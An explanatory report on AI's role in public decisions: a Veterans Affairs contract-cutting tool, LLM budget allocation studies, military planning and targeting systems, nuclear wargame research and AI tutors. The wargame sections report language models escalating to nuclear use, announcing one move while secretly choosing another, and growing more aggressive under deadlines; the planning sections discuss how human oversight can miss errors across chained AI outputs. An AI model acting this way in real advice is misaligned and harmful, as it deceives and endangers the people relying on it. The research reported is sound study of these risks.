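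Lavingia said that he passed his list to the department's employees with the munchable contracts at the top, and that no contract ended "without human review". The department described its process to ProPublica as "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by subject experts, senior leaders and contracting officials. But many employees told reporters they could not see who made the final decisions. Some recalled that in an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, they had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters.

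Lavingia also told Fahrenthold and colleagues that he had identified more than 4,000 possible cuts and that nobody seemed to listen. By then, he said, power had shifted back to the department after the failure in February. His figure is about twice ProPublica's, and the two may refer to different versions of the list. If his account is right, the tool had little authority, mainly because its sponsors had already lost their credibility.

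On the five degrees, the tool drafted a list and came close to recommending a default. A contract continued unless an official ended it. Under a different procedure a month earlier, on 21 February, officials received 1,049 contract actions, which can be whole contracts or single orders under them, and had less than 11 hours to review them and report back. Some offices missed the deadline. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) reports that the head of one contracting office told the department's inspector general that senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. For those contracts, the default was cancellation. If Lavingia's list had gone through that procedure, the software would in effect have been deciding subject to veto.

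In June 2025, two senators on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) asked the inspector general to look into the cancellations, including the use of AI and what had happened to each contract Lavingia identified. The committee's Democratic staff had reviewed more than 650 terminated contracts and judged that most were for services to veterans or critical operations. The department denied that the cuts would harm care.

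In September 2026, the inspector general reported that the department had terminated 435 contracts worth about $1.1 billion, out of 2,210 contract actions reviewed, and that the other 1,775 were reinstated or never terminated, according to Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*. The 2,210 actions appear to come from lists that the department had sent to Congress, and are not the same set as the roughly 2,000 contracts that the tool flagged. The inspector general also found that staff had generally followed the rules for terminating contracts, according to Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*. Those rules govern how an agency ends a contract, so an official can follow them and still cancel a contract that should have been kept.

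People made errors in these reports as large as the model's. The department told Congress that one contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when the true figure was about $74 million. A tracking dashboard had miscalculated the values, and the officials who compiled the lists did not know contracting terms. In July 2025 the department claimed that it had terminated or was terminating 1,667 contracts, but the real number was 366. Most of the rest had ended normally, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. The department's first total for terminated contracts was $120.9 billion, although in March 2025 it had valued its whole portfolio at a little over half that (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*).

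So the tool should be compared with the real alternative, a rushed official with a faulty spreadsheet, rather than with a careful official who has plenty of time. Lavingia's method was in one way easier to scrutinise than the official's, because he published his code and instructions in late March and outsiders could point to the lines that caused the trouble. Publication also led contractors to write to ask him how to keep their contracts from being cut. If the department had kept using the tool, suppliers would have had good reason to fill the first 10,000 characters of every contract with references to patient care.

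### Asking models for a whole budget

Lavingia told the model what to value, though vaguely. *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, tested how models allocate public money with much less guidance. The two researchers told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 that they were public policy experts and asked them to divide the social budgets of Spain, set at $390 billion, and Germany, set at $1.2 trillion. Each model received a short description of the country's problems and a list of 72 budget lines in 12 areas, and had to make the shares add up to 100 per cent. Each produced six budgets per country, 48 in total.

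The researchers compared the answers with approximate real spending in Europe. The third column below adds a baseline, the share each area would get if the money were divided equally among the 72 lines.

| Area | Average of the four models | Equal split over 72 lines | Approximate real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 6.9% | 40–45% |
| Health | 18.6% | 15.3% | 25–30% |
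| Children and family | 5.9% | 8.3% | 8–10% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 9.7% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 9.7% | 1–3% |

The pension and housing figures are for Spain. Germany's were close, at 14.1 per cent for pensions and 8.2 per cent for housing. In Spain, the average would give pensions and older people about $60 billion, compared with at least $156 billion based on the country's real shares.

The researchers conclude that the models have an implicit social policy and that it reflects public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. This is plausible, but they did not measure public debate, and the table suggests another explanation. Housing had seven lines on the list and pensions had five. An equal split across the lines would have given housing nearly five times its real share, and the models gave it slightly less than that. Claude gave pensions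 25.6 per cent in Spain, so the models were not simply splitting the money equally, but the way the list was divided may have influenced the result a good deal. Merging the seven housing lines into one and running the experiment again would test this.

The comparison with real spending is also flawed. The midpoints of the researchers' real shares, including 7 per cent for disability, add up to about 94 per cent, which leaves about 6 per cent for everything else. The models had to fund education, justice, the environment and several other areas from the same total, so they were bound to give less to pensions. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even if those other areas had taken a third of the money, pensions at their real weight would still have received more than a quarter of the total.

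Real spending does not show what a country ought to spend, either. Spain may spend too little on housing, and a model that recommended more could be right. The stronger criticism is that most pension spending goes to people who have earned a legal right to it, so a finance minister who budgeted 15 per cent for pensions would have to change the law or break it. The researchers did not tell the models what the two governments had already promised, and the models may have treated the task as a question about priorities rather than a real budget. A fairer test would state the existing entitlements and ask how to divide what is left.

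Some of the results matter however a budget should be divided. When given the same request repeatedly, DeepSeek allocated between 7 and 24 per cent to health in Spain, or $27 billion to $94 billion. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for Germany as for Spain, although the descriptions of the two countries differed. Only Claude changed its proposals noticeably, by moving health ahead of pensions in Germany. A finance ministry would want to know about such behaviour before using a model even for first drafts. It would also have to repeat the test on newer models, because GPT-4o dated from 2024 and none of the four models was the newest of its kind when the paper appeared.

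The statistical tests deserve less weight than the averages. The researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the results together to check whether some models tend to rank higher than others. With 24 budgets per country, its statistic cannot exceed 23, but they report 49.5 for spending on justice in Spain. They also used the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs each budget from one model with each budget from another and counts how often the first allocates more. Six budgets from each model make 36 pairs, but the paper reports a count of 628 for pensions.

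Such numbers are possible only if the researchers treated every budget line as a separate observation. Pensions have five lines, so six budgets would give 30 figures per model and 900 pairs. But the five lines in one budget come from a single answer and draw on the same money, so counting them as independent evidence makes the results look more certain than they are. The main difference remains even if each budget is counted once. All six of Claude's Spanish budgets gave pensions between 24 and 26 per cent, and all six of DeepSeek's gave between 12 and 20. If the two models behaved alike, chance would separate their budgets this completely about 2 times in 924.

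### Choosing projects from residents' votes

Participatory budgeting lets residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. This gives an AI system a much clearer task than dividing a national budget, because the votes set the goal. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, tested language models on this task.

Suppose a town has 500,000 to spend. A playground costs 300,000 and has 45 residents' approval, a library extension costs 250,000 and has 42, and street lights cost 200,000 and have 40. A standard method, the greedy algorithm, selects projects in order of approvals per unit of money, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. Per 100,000 spent, the lights get 20 approvals, the library 16.8 and the playground 15. The algorithm therefore picks the lights and the library, with 82 approvals, although the lights and the playground would have used the whole budget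 and collected 85. The greedy algorithm can miss the best choice, but a theorem limits the loss. It shows that adding one more project to the selection, ignoring the budget, always brings the total to at least the best achievable within the budget.

The result depends on how one defines a benefit. Damle and Faltings describe a second definition, in which an approved project's value to a voter rises in proportion to its cost. The cost then cancels out of the ratio, and the algorithm takes projects in order of approvals. It picks the playground first, skips the library extension because it no longer fits the budget, and adds the lights. With the same votes, the town now gets a playground instead of a library extension.

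Damle and Faltings chose 24 voting exercises from a public library of about 1,200. In each, about 75 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had voted on 10 or 20 projects with a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The researchers had three open models choose the projects and scored their choices against the greedy algorithm's. They tried three instructions: to follow the greedy algorithm step by step, to treat the task as packing the most value into a limited space, or to assemble several small sets of projects and then build the final choice from them.

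Damle and Faltings also varied the information they gave the models about the voters. In one version the models received the votes as numbers, and in another as descriptions in ordinary language. In the last they received no votes, only the project descriptions and each voter's details, such as age, sex and education. Damle and Faltings report that performance depended on the instruction, and that the models often did better with descriptions in words than with numbers. Without the votes, the models were still competitive, and sometimes did better than with them.

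The study gives a city little reason to use a language model when it already has residents' votes, because a few lines of code can run the greedy algorithm faster and without errors. Models could be more useful where residents write comments instead of filling in ballots. The evidence for this is encouraging but limited, because GPT-4o wrote the study's descriptions by rewording numerical votes, and real comments are vaguer and sometimes contradict themselves.

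In the version without votes, a resident who disagrees with others of the same age and education has no influence on the result. A model may still choose projects that most people would have approved, for example by correctly guessing that young parents tend to like playgrounds. But the models may have done well in this version partly because some projects are popular or cheap enough to win in almost any group. Comparing their choices with a guess that ignored the voters altogether would help settle this.

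### How a model's draft can change the budget

Reading a model's answer may change what a person wants, even if that person is free to reject it, as people were in all these experiments. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* summarises two experiments by Fisher and colleagues from 2024 in which people talked to a model with a liberal leaning, a conservative leaning or none. In one, participants gave their opinions on political topics. In the other, they divided a budget among four areas of government before and after the conversation. People moved towards the model's position, even when it conflicted with their original views, and largely without noticing. Knowing more about AI weakened the effect but did not remove it.

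The participants had no real money to spend and no voters to answer to. A finance official with years of experience and a ministry's files would probably be harder to sway. A persuasive colleague can change people's minds too, but a model differs mainly in how many people it can reach. If thirty ministries ask the same model for a first draft, a bias towards housing could enter all thirty budgets, and officials who compared their budgets would take their agreement as a sign that they were right. Nobody has yet tested whether model-written budgets like those for Spain and Germany change what people want to spend, and the researchers name this as a next step. In the meantime, an official can write down her own figures before she opens the draft, to see how far she has moved from them.

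### What AI does in budgeting now

Governments now use AI mainly for peripheral budget tasks: checking requests, sorting existing contracts and helping to run tenders. US officials also used it to pick out humanities grants for cancellation, which ended in a court ruling. In these cases, a person still made the formal decision. But sorting can itself involve substantial choices. For the Veterans Affairs tool, its author had to decide what counts as patient care and which work employees should do, and he did so in a day.

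No experiment here shows that AI can divide a national budget better than a finance ministry. The models were tested without the laws, contracts and past promises that fix most spending in advance, and their budgets affected no one. A ministry could learn more by giving a current model its actual files, having it draft a full budget each year, and publishing that draft alongside the ministry's own. After a few years, auditors could tell whether the model or the ministry had forecast costs more accurately and which had overlooked more legal commitments. An audit could not settle which balance between pensions and housing was better, but voters would at least see both proposals.

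## AI in military deployment

Suppose a hostile state mines a strait and stops merchant ships from using it. A military response involves four decisions. The government must decide whether to use force, and then which ships, aircraft and troops to send and where to base them. Commanders must choose a plan, such as whether to clear the mines or attack the missile batteries on the shore first. Someone must then decide which batteries to hit. AI now has a part in at least the last three decisions, and its part is largest in the last.

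| Decision | Who formally makes it in the United States | AI's known part in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use force | The President, while Congress has the power to declare war | No public sign of a direct role, though models may shape the assessments leaders read |
| Where to send forces | The Secretary of Defense, who assigns units to regional commands | Generates logistics options and helps divide resources within a region |
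| Which plan to follow | The commander of the region | Drafts and compares plans |
| Which target to strike | Commanders and the officers they authorise | Proposes and ranks targets |

There is little evidence on AI's role in deciding where forces go, and most of it comes from the commands themselves. In June 2026 DefenseScoop, a trade news site, reported that US commands were using AI to generate war plans "faster and sooner", and that nuclear and mobility forces were using it to find more and better logistics options. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts working beside the staff of Transportation Command, which moves US forces and their supplies, built dozens of prototype apps during the war with Iran. Her source was the command's chief data and AI officer.

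Logistics often limits where a government can send forces. If planning software finds only one port that can unload tanks within ten days, the defence secretary has little left to decide. If the software ruled out a second port because it had the wrong depth for the harbour, that error would determine where the army lands.

### From a mission to an order

Military staffs plan in roughly four steps. They begin with mission analysis, working out what the commander wants, what forces are available and what the enemy could do. They then develop several courses of action, or candidate plans for reaching the objective. Next they compare these plans, often by playing each out against likely enemy responses. The commander picks one, and the staff turn it into an order that gives every unit its task.

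Much of military planning consists of gathering facts. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* describes staff officers spending hundreds of hours collecting unit readiness reports, ammunition stocks and the weights that road bridges can carry, often from computer systems that do not connect. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, picked Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a prototype meant to speed this up with language models. The US commands for the Pacific and Europe were due to receive it first.

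The military could use Thunderforge at every step. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted software that summarises large amounts of information, drafts plans and orders, runs automated wargames and compares the risks of each course of action. The first two commands due to get it also expected to use it to allocate resources across a theatre of operations, which partly means deciding where forces go.

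Scale AI promised that its tools would be "always under human oversight", but an officer who reviews each step separately could miss an error that runs through all of them. Suppose the model wrongly assumes that ships can clear the mines in two days. The mission analysis will understate the danger, the draft plans will send tankers in too early, and the wargame will show those plans succeeding. Because the three documents agree, the commander may not notice the error. A staff could guard against this by having different people, or at least a different model, run the wargame.

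COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army's research laboratory, has a narrower task, which counts as drafting on the five degrees of delegation. An officer describes the mission, terrain and forces, in words or with a map, and a language model supplied with extracts from military doctrine returns plans that assign a task to every unit. The officer chooses a plan, asks for changes in ordinary language and approves the result, which the software then simulates.

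### Tests of AI planners

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested its planning system in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge and each friendly unit destroyed. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system, simulated each plan ten times, and compared the results with 15 attempts by a human expert.

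The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 per cent less than the expert on average. COA-GPT was at a disadvantage because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert steered the units throughout with a mouse and keyboard. Goecks and Waytowich think this may explain why its plans lost more friendly units. Its scores improved after human feedback, which consisted of the same two instructions each time, including one to split its ground forces and send them at the enemy artillery. The enemy mostly defended fixed positions, so the test did not measure how well a plan would work against an opponent who adapts.

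The scoring rule would matter a great deal in real use because it treats the loss of one friendly unit as offset by the destruction of one enemy unit. A general defending a capital might accept that rate, but one running a peacekeeping mission almost certainly would not. Someone with the authority to set the rate has to choose it, as with the weights in a budget. By July 2026 the Army was trying COA-GPT in a large field experiment in California. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says the system could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no test results for that claim.

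The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly, in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Not all the plans would have worked, and a general told Breaking Defense (2025) that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, which would mean 90 invalid options in every 300, though the Air Force thought a correction would raise the rate above 90 per cent.

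The most quoted result comes from the third experiment, in September 2025, in which tools from six companies and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain planned responses to problems such as protecting a disabled ship. The tools took less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for the people. The best tool's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the people's plans.

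Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution about the AI tools' lead over human planners. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the briefing data so that its software could read them. The human planners had an hour to work on unfamiliar problems, using unclassified substitutes for their usual data, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The Air Force also compared the best of six tools with the typical human result, though a comparison with the best human team would be fairer. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

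Still, tired people face unfamiliar problems in real crises too. The experiment is decent evidence that software can draft a workable tactical plan faster than a staff under pressure, if someone has already prepared the data.

The main figure for Thunderforge comes from its vendor. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, promises to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 per cent. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary that describes the same book, attributes the number to independent testing by an unnamed defence research organisation and applies it only to mission analysis. If mission analysis takes a quarter of the planning time, cutting it by 36 per cent shortens the whole process by only 9 per cent. The summary also reports that the quality of the work was equal to or better than that of control groups, but readers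 cannot check this without the tester's name or method.

### The campaign against Iran

In 2026 the United States used AI in a large war, Operation Epic Fury against Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes this use, drawing on press reports and Pentagon data. US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders find targets. With it, the command generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

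These figures show that AI helped select targets on a large scale, but not how many proposals officers rejected, how long anyone looked at each one, or how often the system was wrong. A high rejection rate would suggest that officers kept real authority over the list, but a low rate would not prove otherwise.

Military Times has connected a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, with the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting, but AI's role remains an allegation. The deaths alone do not show that AI chose the school. A missile could hit a school because of an old map, an analyst's mistake, a stray weapon or a model that misread an image. Nobody can responsibly blame or clear the software without a record of who or what proposed the target, how old the information was, who approved the target and what checks they made first.

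Members of Congress took up the wider issue on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or an AI company. Their warnings are informed opinion about a risk, not findings about particular strikes. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

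Even a complete account of Maven in Iran would mostly concern the fourth decision. The President had already chosen to fight, and commanders had already moved ships and aircraft into range. Targeting can affect the earlier choices, though. A leader who believes that software can find 1,000 targets in a day may expect a short war and be more willing to start one. This is a conjecture about how leaders think, but if it is right, a targeting tool could influence the decision to use force without anyone consulting it.

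Militaries are expanding their use of such systems. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version of Maven was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence continuously and gives commanders options within seconds. Richards and Arrington (2026) write in *The Machine Staff* that Agent Network leaves target selection to human judgment. They favour using AI to shrink headquarters by cutting the number of people who produce information while keeping about as many to coordinate it and answer for it. They warn that a small staff may not cope when it loses a network link or a section chief. It would also have fewer people to notice a bad recommendation.

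### Language models in simulated crises

No government has let a language model decide whether to go to war, so researchers study the question with war games. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had language models, now several generations old, run invented countries. Most of the models escalated conflicts, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

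Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, it assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had chosen the action learned of the change. Across 21 games, each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of one game against itself.

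| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, so Gemini's 7 per cent represents a single case of total war, which it chose deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached total war twice, both times by accident. In one case, it ordered a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the game escalated this to total war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

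GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it won six of eight, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level above threatening strategic strikes. A defence ministry that tested the model only in open-ended scenarios could have judged it safe. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not account for the whole change.

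The rules of the game probably explain much of the aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would usually have lost territory. The instructions also described one leader as highly tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. A real president faces voters, allies, generals who may object, and the prospect of dying in the war. Payne did not have people play the same game, so the results do not show that models are more aggressive than human leaders would be under those rules.

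A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge.

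Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting nuclear use per choice rather than per game. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of such games would include it. That is half the rate Payne found, and the rest of the gap presumably comes from his rules, the interaction between opponents and the different models. A low rate per answer can therefore add up to a high risk when a system advises a government throughout a crisis.

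Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. The inconsistency between runs is harder to excuse, because a staff officer who asks once will see one confident answer and not know that the next might be the opposite. Asking several times would at least reveal the disagreement.

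Neither study tested how leaders respond to a model's advice, which is the more likely way for AI to affect a decision to use force. The studies still give governments good reason to test any AI adviser over long crises and under deadlines before relying on it.

### The speed argument

The case for handing military decisions to AI rests largely on speed. The argument is that the slower side loses, AI decides faster than people, and having a person check its decisions gives up that advantage, so people must step back. *Media Monitor* reports that the US military's Joint Warfighting Concept holds that the force that decides faster wins. Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity's Last Order* that more advanced AI could make war too fast for human thought. He still gives people a decisive role through the commander's intent, the purpose a commander sets for the forces to pursue.

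The argument that machines should make firing decisions because people are too slow is strongest for defence against incoming missiles. A ship's crew may have only seconds to react, and navies have used automatic guns for this purpose since the 1980s. People still set the limits in advance by deciding when to switch the gun on and what it may shoot at. The argument is much weaker for attacks on fixed targets such as bridges or barracks, because people have more time to decide.

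Between these cases, the third premise is often false because checking a plan takes less time than writing one. In the Air Force's third experiment, people took 19 minutes to produce a plan and the software took less than one. If a commander then spends ten minutes checking either plan, the human plan is ready after 29 minutes and the AI plan in under 11. The force still saves about 18 minutes, and a person still makes the decision.

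Large numbers of targets are a harder problem, but a military can partly solve it by adding staff. Giving each of 1,000 targets a ten-minute check takes about 167 hours of work, or seven people on duty at all times for a day. Kane and Chaudhry cite a more recent rate of 5,000 targets in a day, which would require 35 people on duty. That is a small number for a large military, although the checkers would need training and access to the intelligence behind each target. A commander who says there is no time to check may have decided to make the headquarters smaller or not to pay for checkers.

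Speed matters in planning when the enemy is already moving. A staff that takes two days to revise its plan may find that the enemy has left the area it meant to attack. This is a good reason to let AI draft and compare plans, but less reason to let it choose one, because the commander's choice among three drafts takes only a small part of the two days.

Decisions about where to send forces usually leave time for people to debate them. A carrier group needs more than a week to cross the Pacific, so an afternoon spent arguing about whether to send it adds little delay. Faster calculation can still help, for example by finding another port when the enemy closes the first, but an official can approve the change within the hour.

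The decision to start a war almost never has to be made in minutes. The main exception is a warning of nuclear attack, since a missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. Acting quickly is also most dangerous in that case, because the warning may be false and nobody can recall a missile launched in response. Payne's results are another reason for caution, because GPT-5.2 became most willing to use nuclear weapons under extreme time pressure, the same condition in which AI's speed is supposed to justify using it.

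A defender of delegation could reply that a country cannot set the pace of a war alone, and that if it waits for its generals, it may lose to an enemy that lets software command its forces. This is a real problem in fast fighting, and it gives both sides a reason to agree on limits. It is a weaker argument for automating the decision to go to war, because a country can answer a fast attack with defences it authorised beforehand and then take time to decide what to do next.

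### Rules on human judgment

The clearest commitments concern nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use these weapons. These statements cover the final choice, so a president who decides alone, based on a warning that a model has summarised and options that it has drafted, would still be keeping the promise.

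For other weapons, the main US rule is Pentagon directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it does not cover software that drafts war plans. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress.

Recent policy has put more weight on speed. Kane and Chaudhry describe a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 that requires the military to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing rules not set in law. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for reliable and controllable AI, but names no office to ensure this and provides no money for it. A 30-day limit leaves little time to test each new model in long simulated crises.

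### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

A supplier can try to fill gaps in the law by contract. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, barred the military from using Claude to run lethal autonomous weapons or to carry out mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes most of this sequence from the court's opinion. The Iran campaign was under way by 28 February, so the Pentagon was using Claude to rank targets at about the time Hegseth declared the model a danger to the Pentagon's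 own systems.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, ruling that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court ruled on the department's power to exclude a supplier and did not decide how much control people should keep over weapons.

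The Pentagon reasonably argues that the government, rather than its suppliers, should set limits on the armed forces. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during a war. But a contract that permits "any lawful use" restricts the military only as much as the law does, and the law has few rules on autonomous weapons. A developer may also know better than its customer what its model cannot do reliably.

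Contract terms are a weak safeguard, since a government can buy elsewhere. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI for its most secret networks from one to eight. A limit written into law would apply to all eight. Anthropic's two conditions also did not cover most military decisions. Neither would stop a command from using a model to draft a war plan or recommend where to send a fleet.

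## AI in setting curricula

AI plays its largest part in schools when individual pupils work on exercises, just as its largest part in the armed forces is in the decision closest to the fighting. Setting a curriculum involves three separate powers. A ministry, state or school board sets what all pupils must learn, for example that every fourteen-year-old studies the causes of the First World War. A district, school or teacher chooses the materials, such as the history book the class reads. Someone also adapts the order and pace for each pupil, so that one rereads the chapter on alliances while another moves on.

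Teachers have always done most of the work of adapting the curriculum to their pupils, and hardly anyone thinks of it as political. Software can take over this work more easily than decisions about public spending or military deployment. Thousands of small choices about pace can change what a country's pupils learn.

### How a tutor picks the next exercise

Many adaptive tutors estimate, for each skill, the probability *P* that the pupil has mastered it. A standard method, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994, also uses three fixed numbers. A pupil who has the skill may slip and answer wrongly, with probability *s*. A pupil who lacks it may guess correctly, with probability *g*. And a pupil who lacks it may learn it from the exercise, with probability *t*. After a right answer, the tutor revises *P* to

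*P*(1 − *s*) / [*P*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *P*)*g*],

and then closes a fraction *t* of the remaining gap to 1, to allow for learning.

Suppose the tutor starts with a 0.4 probability that a pupil can add fractions, and *s* is 0.1, *g* is 0.2 and *t* is 0.15. One right answer raises the estimate to 0.79, and a second raises it to 0.95. A wrong first answer lowers it to 0.22. Designers often treat 0.95 as mastery, and the tutor then moves on to the next skill on their list. If the company raises the threshold to 0.98, the same pupil needs three right answers instead of two. An engineer could make that change to improve test scores without thinking of it as a decision about the curriculum.

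An AI tutor that controls only the pace of lessons can end up changing the curriculum. Suppose a state requires a history course of six units, with the constitution last, and allows 100 hours for the course. The tutor keeps each pupil on a unit until she has mastered it. Pupils who need 15 hours a unit finish the course in 90 hours. Those who need 25 hours finish four units and never reach the constitution, which the law requires everyone to study. Each decision to keep a pupil on a unit was sensible, but together they produced a curriculum that nobody adopted, in which only quick learners study the constitution.

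Teachers also run out of time, and many classes never reach the last chapter. But teachers skip different things, while an AI tutor with the same settings everywhere would drop the same unit in every school. The tutor's omissions would be much easier to find than those of 10,000 teachers, because its logs record what each pupil missed. A ministry that checked the logs could find the gap within a term and set a minimum number of hours for teaching the constitution.

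Tutors built on language models may not work from a fixed list of skills. They can produce new explanations and examples in every conversation, so parents and inspectors have less to examine in advance.

### Textbooks in South Korea and library books in Iowa

South Korean schools began using AI digital textbooks for English, mathematics and computing in spring 2025. The textbooks were a flagship project of President Yoon Suk Yeol. His government had planned to cover more subjects, but after consultation it held back Korean and home economics and delayed social studies and science until 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). The software therefore started mostly in subjects where people agree on the right answers.

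The political dispute was over whether the AI books should be official textbooks, which schools must use, or supplementary materials, which are optional. Before the books reached classrooms, the National Assembly voted to make them supplementary, but a presidential veto stopped the bill. Adoption stayed in the 30 per cent range in the first half of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed*.

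On 4 August 2025, after Yoon had left office, the Assembly passed the change again. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes bill to switch AI-driven textbooks into 'education materials'* (2025) lists the objections to the books, including resistance from teachers, more screen time, possible harm to literacy and the cost. The opposition replied that the bill would take opportunities away from disadvantaged pupils. The Star's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025) explains that the law now limits textbooks to printed books and e-books, excluding AI learning software. The change lasts until the end of 2027.

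People made the formal decisions throughout, and the legislature withdrew the books' status within months of their launch. Even this quick reversal was expensive for the companies that had built the books. *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026) reports that by November 2026 these companies had laid off developers and cut back on hiring, and a bill to support the industry had stalled. If the books had been in every school for ten years, many more jobs and teaching habits would have depended on them, and the legislature would probably have found it much harder to withdraw their status.

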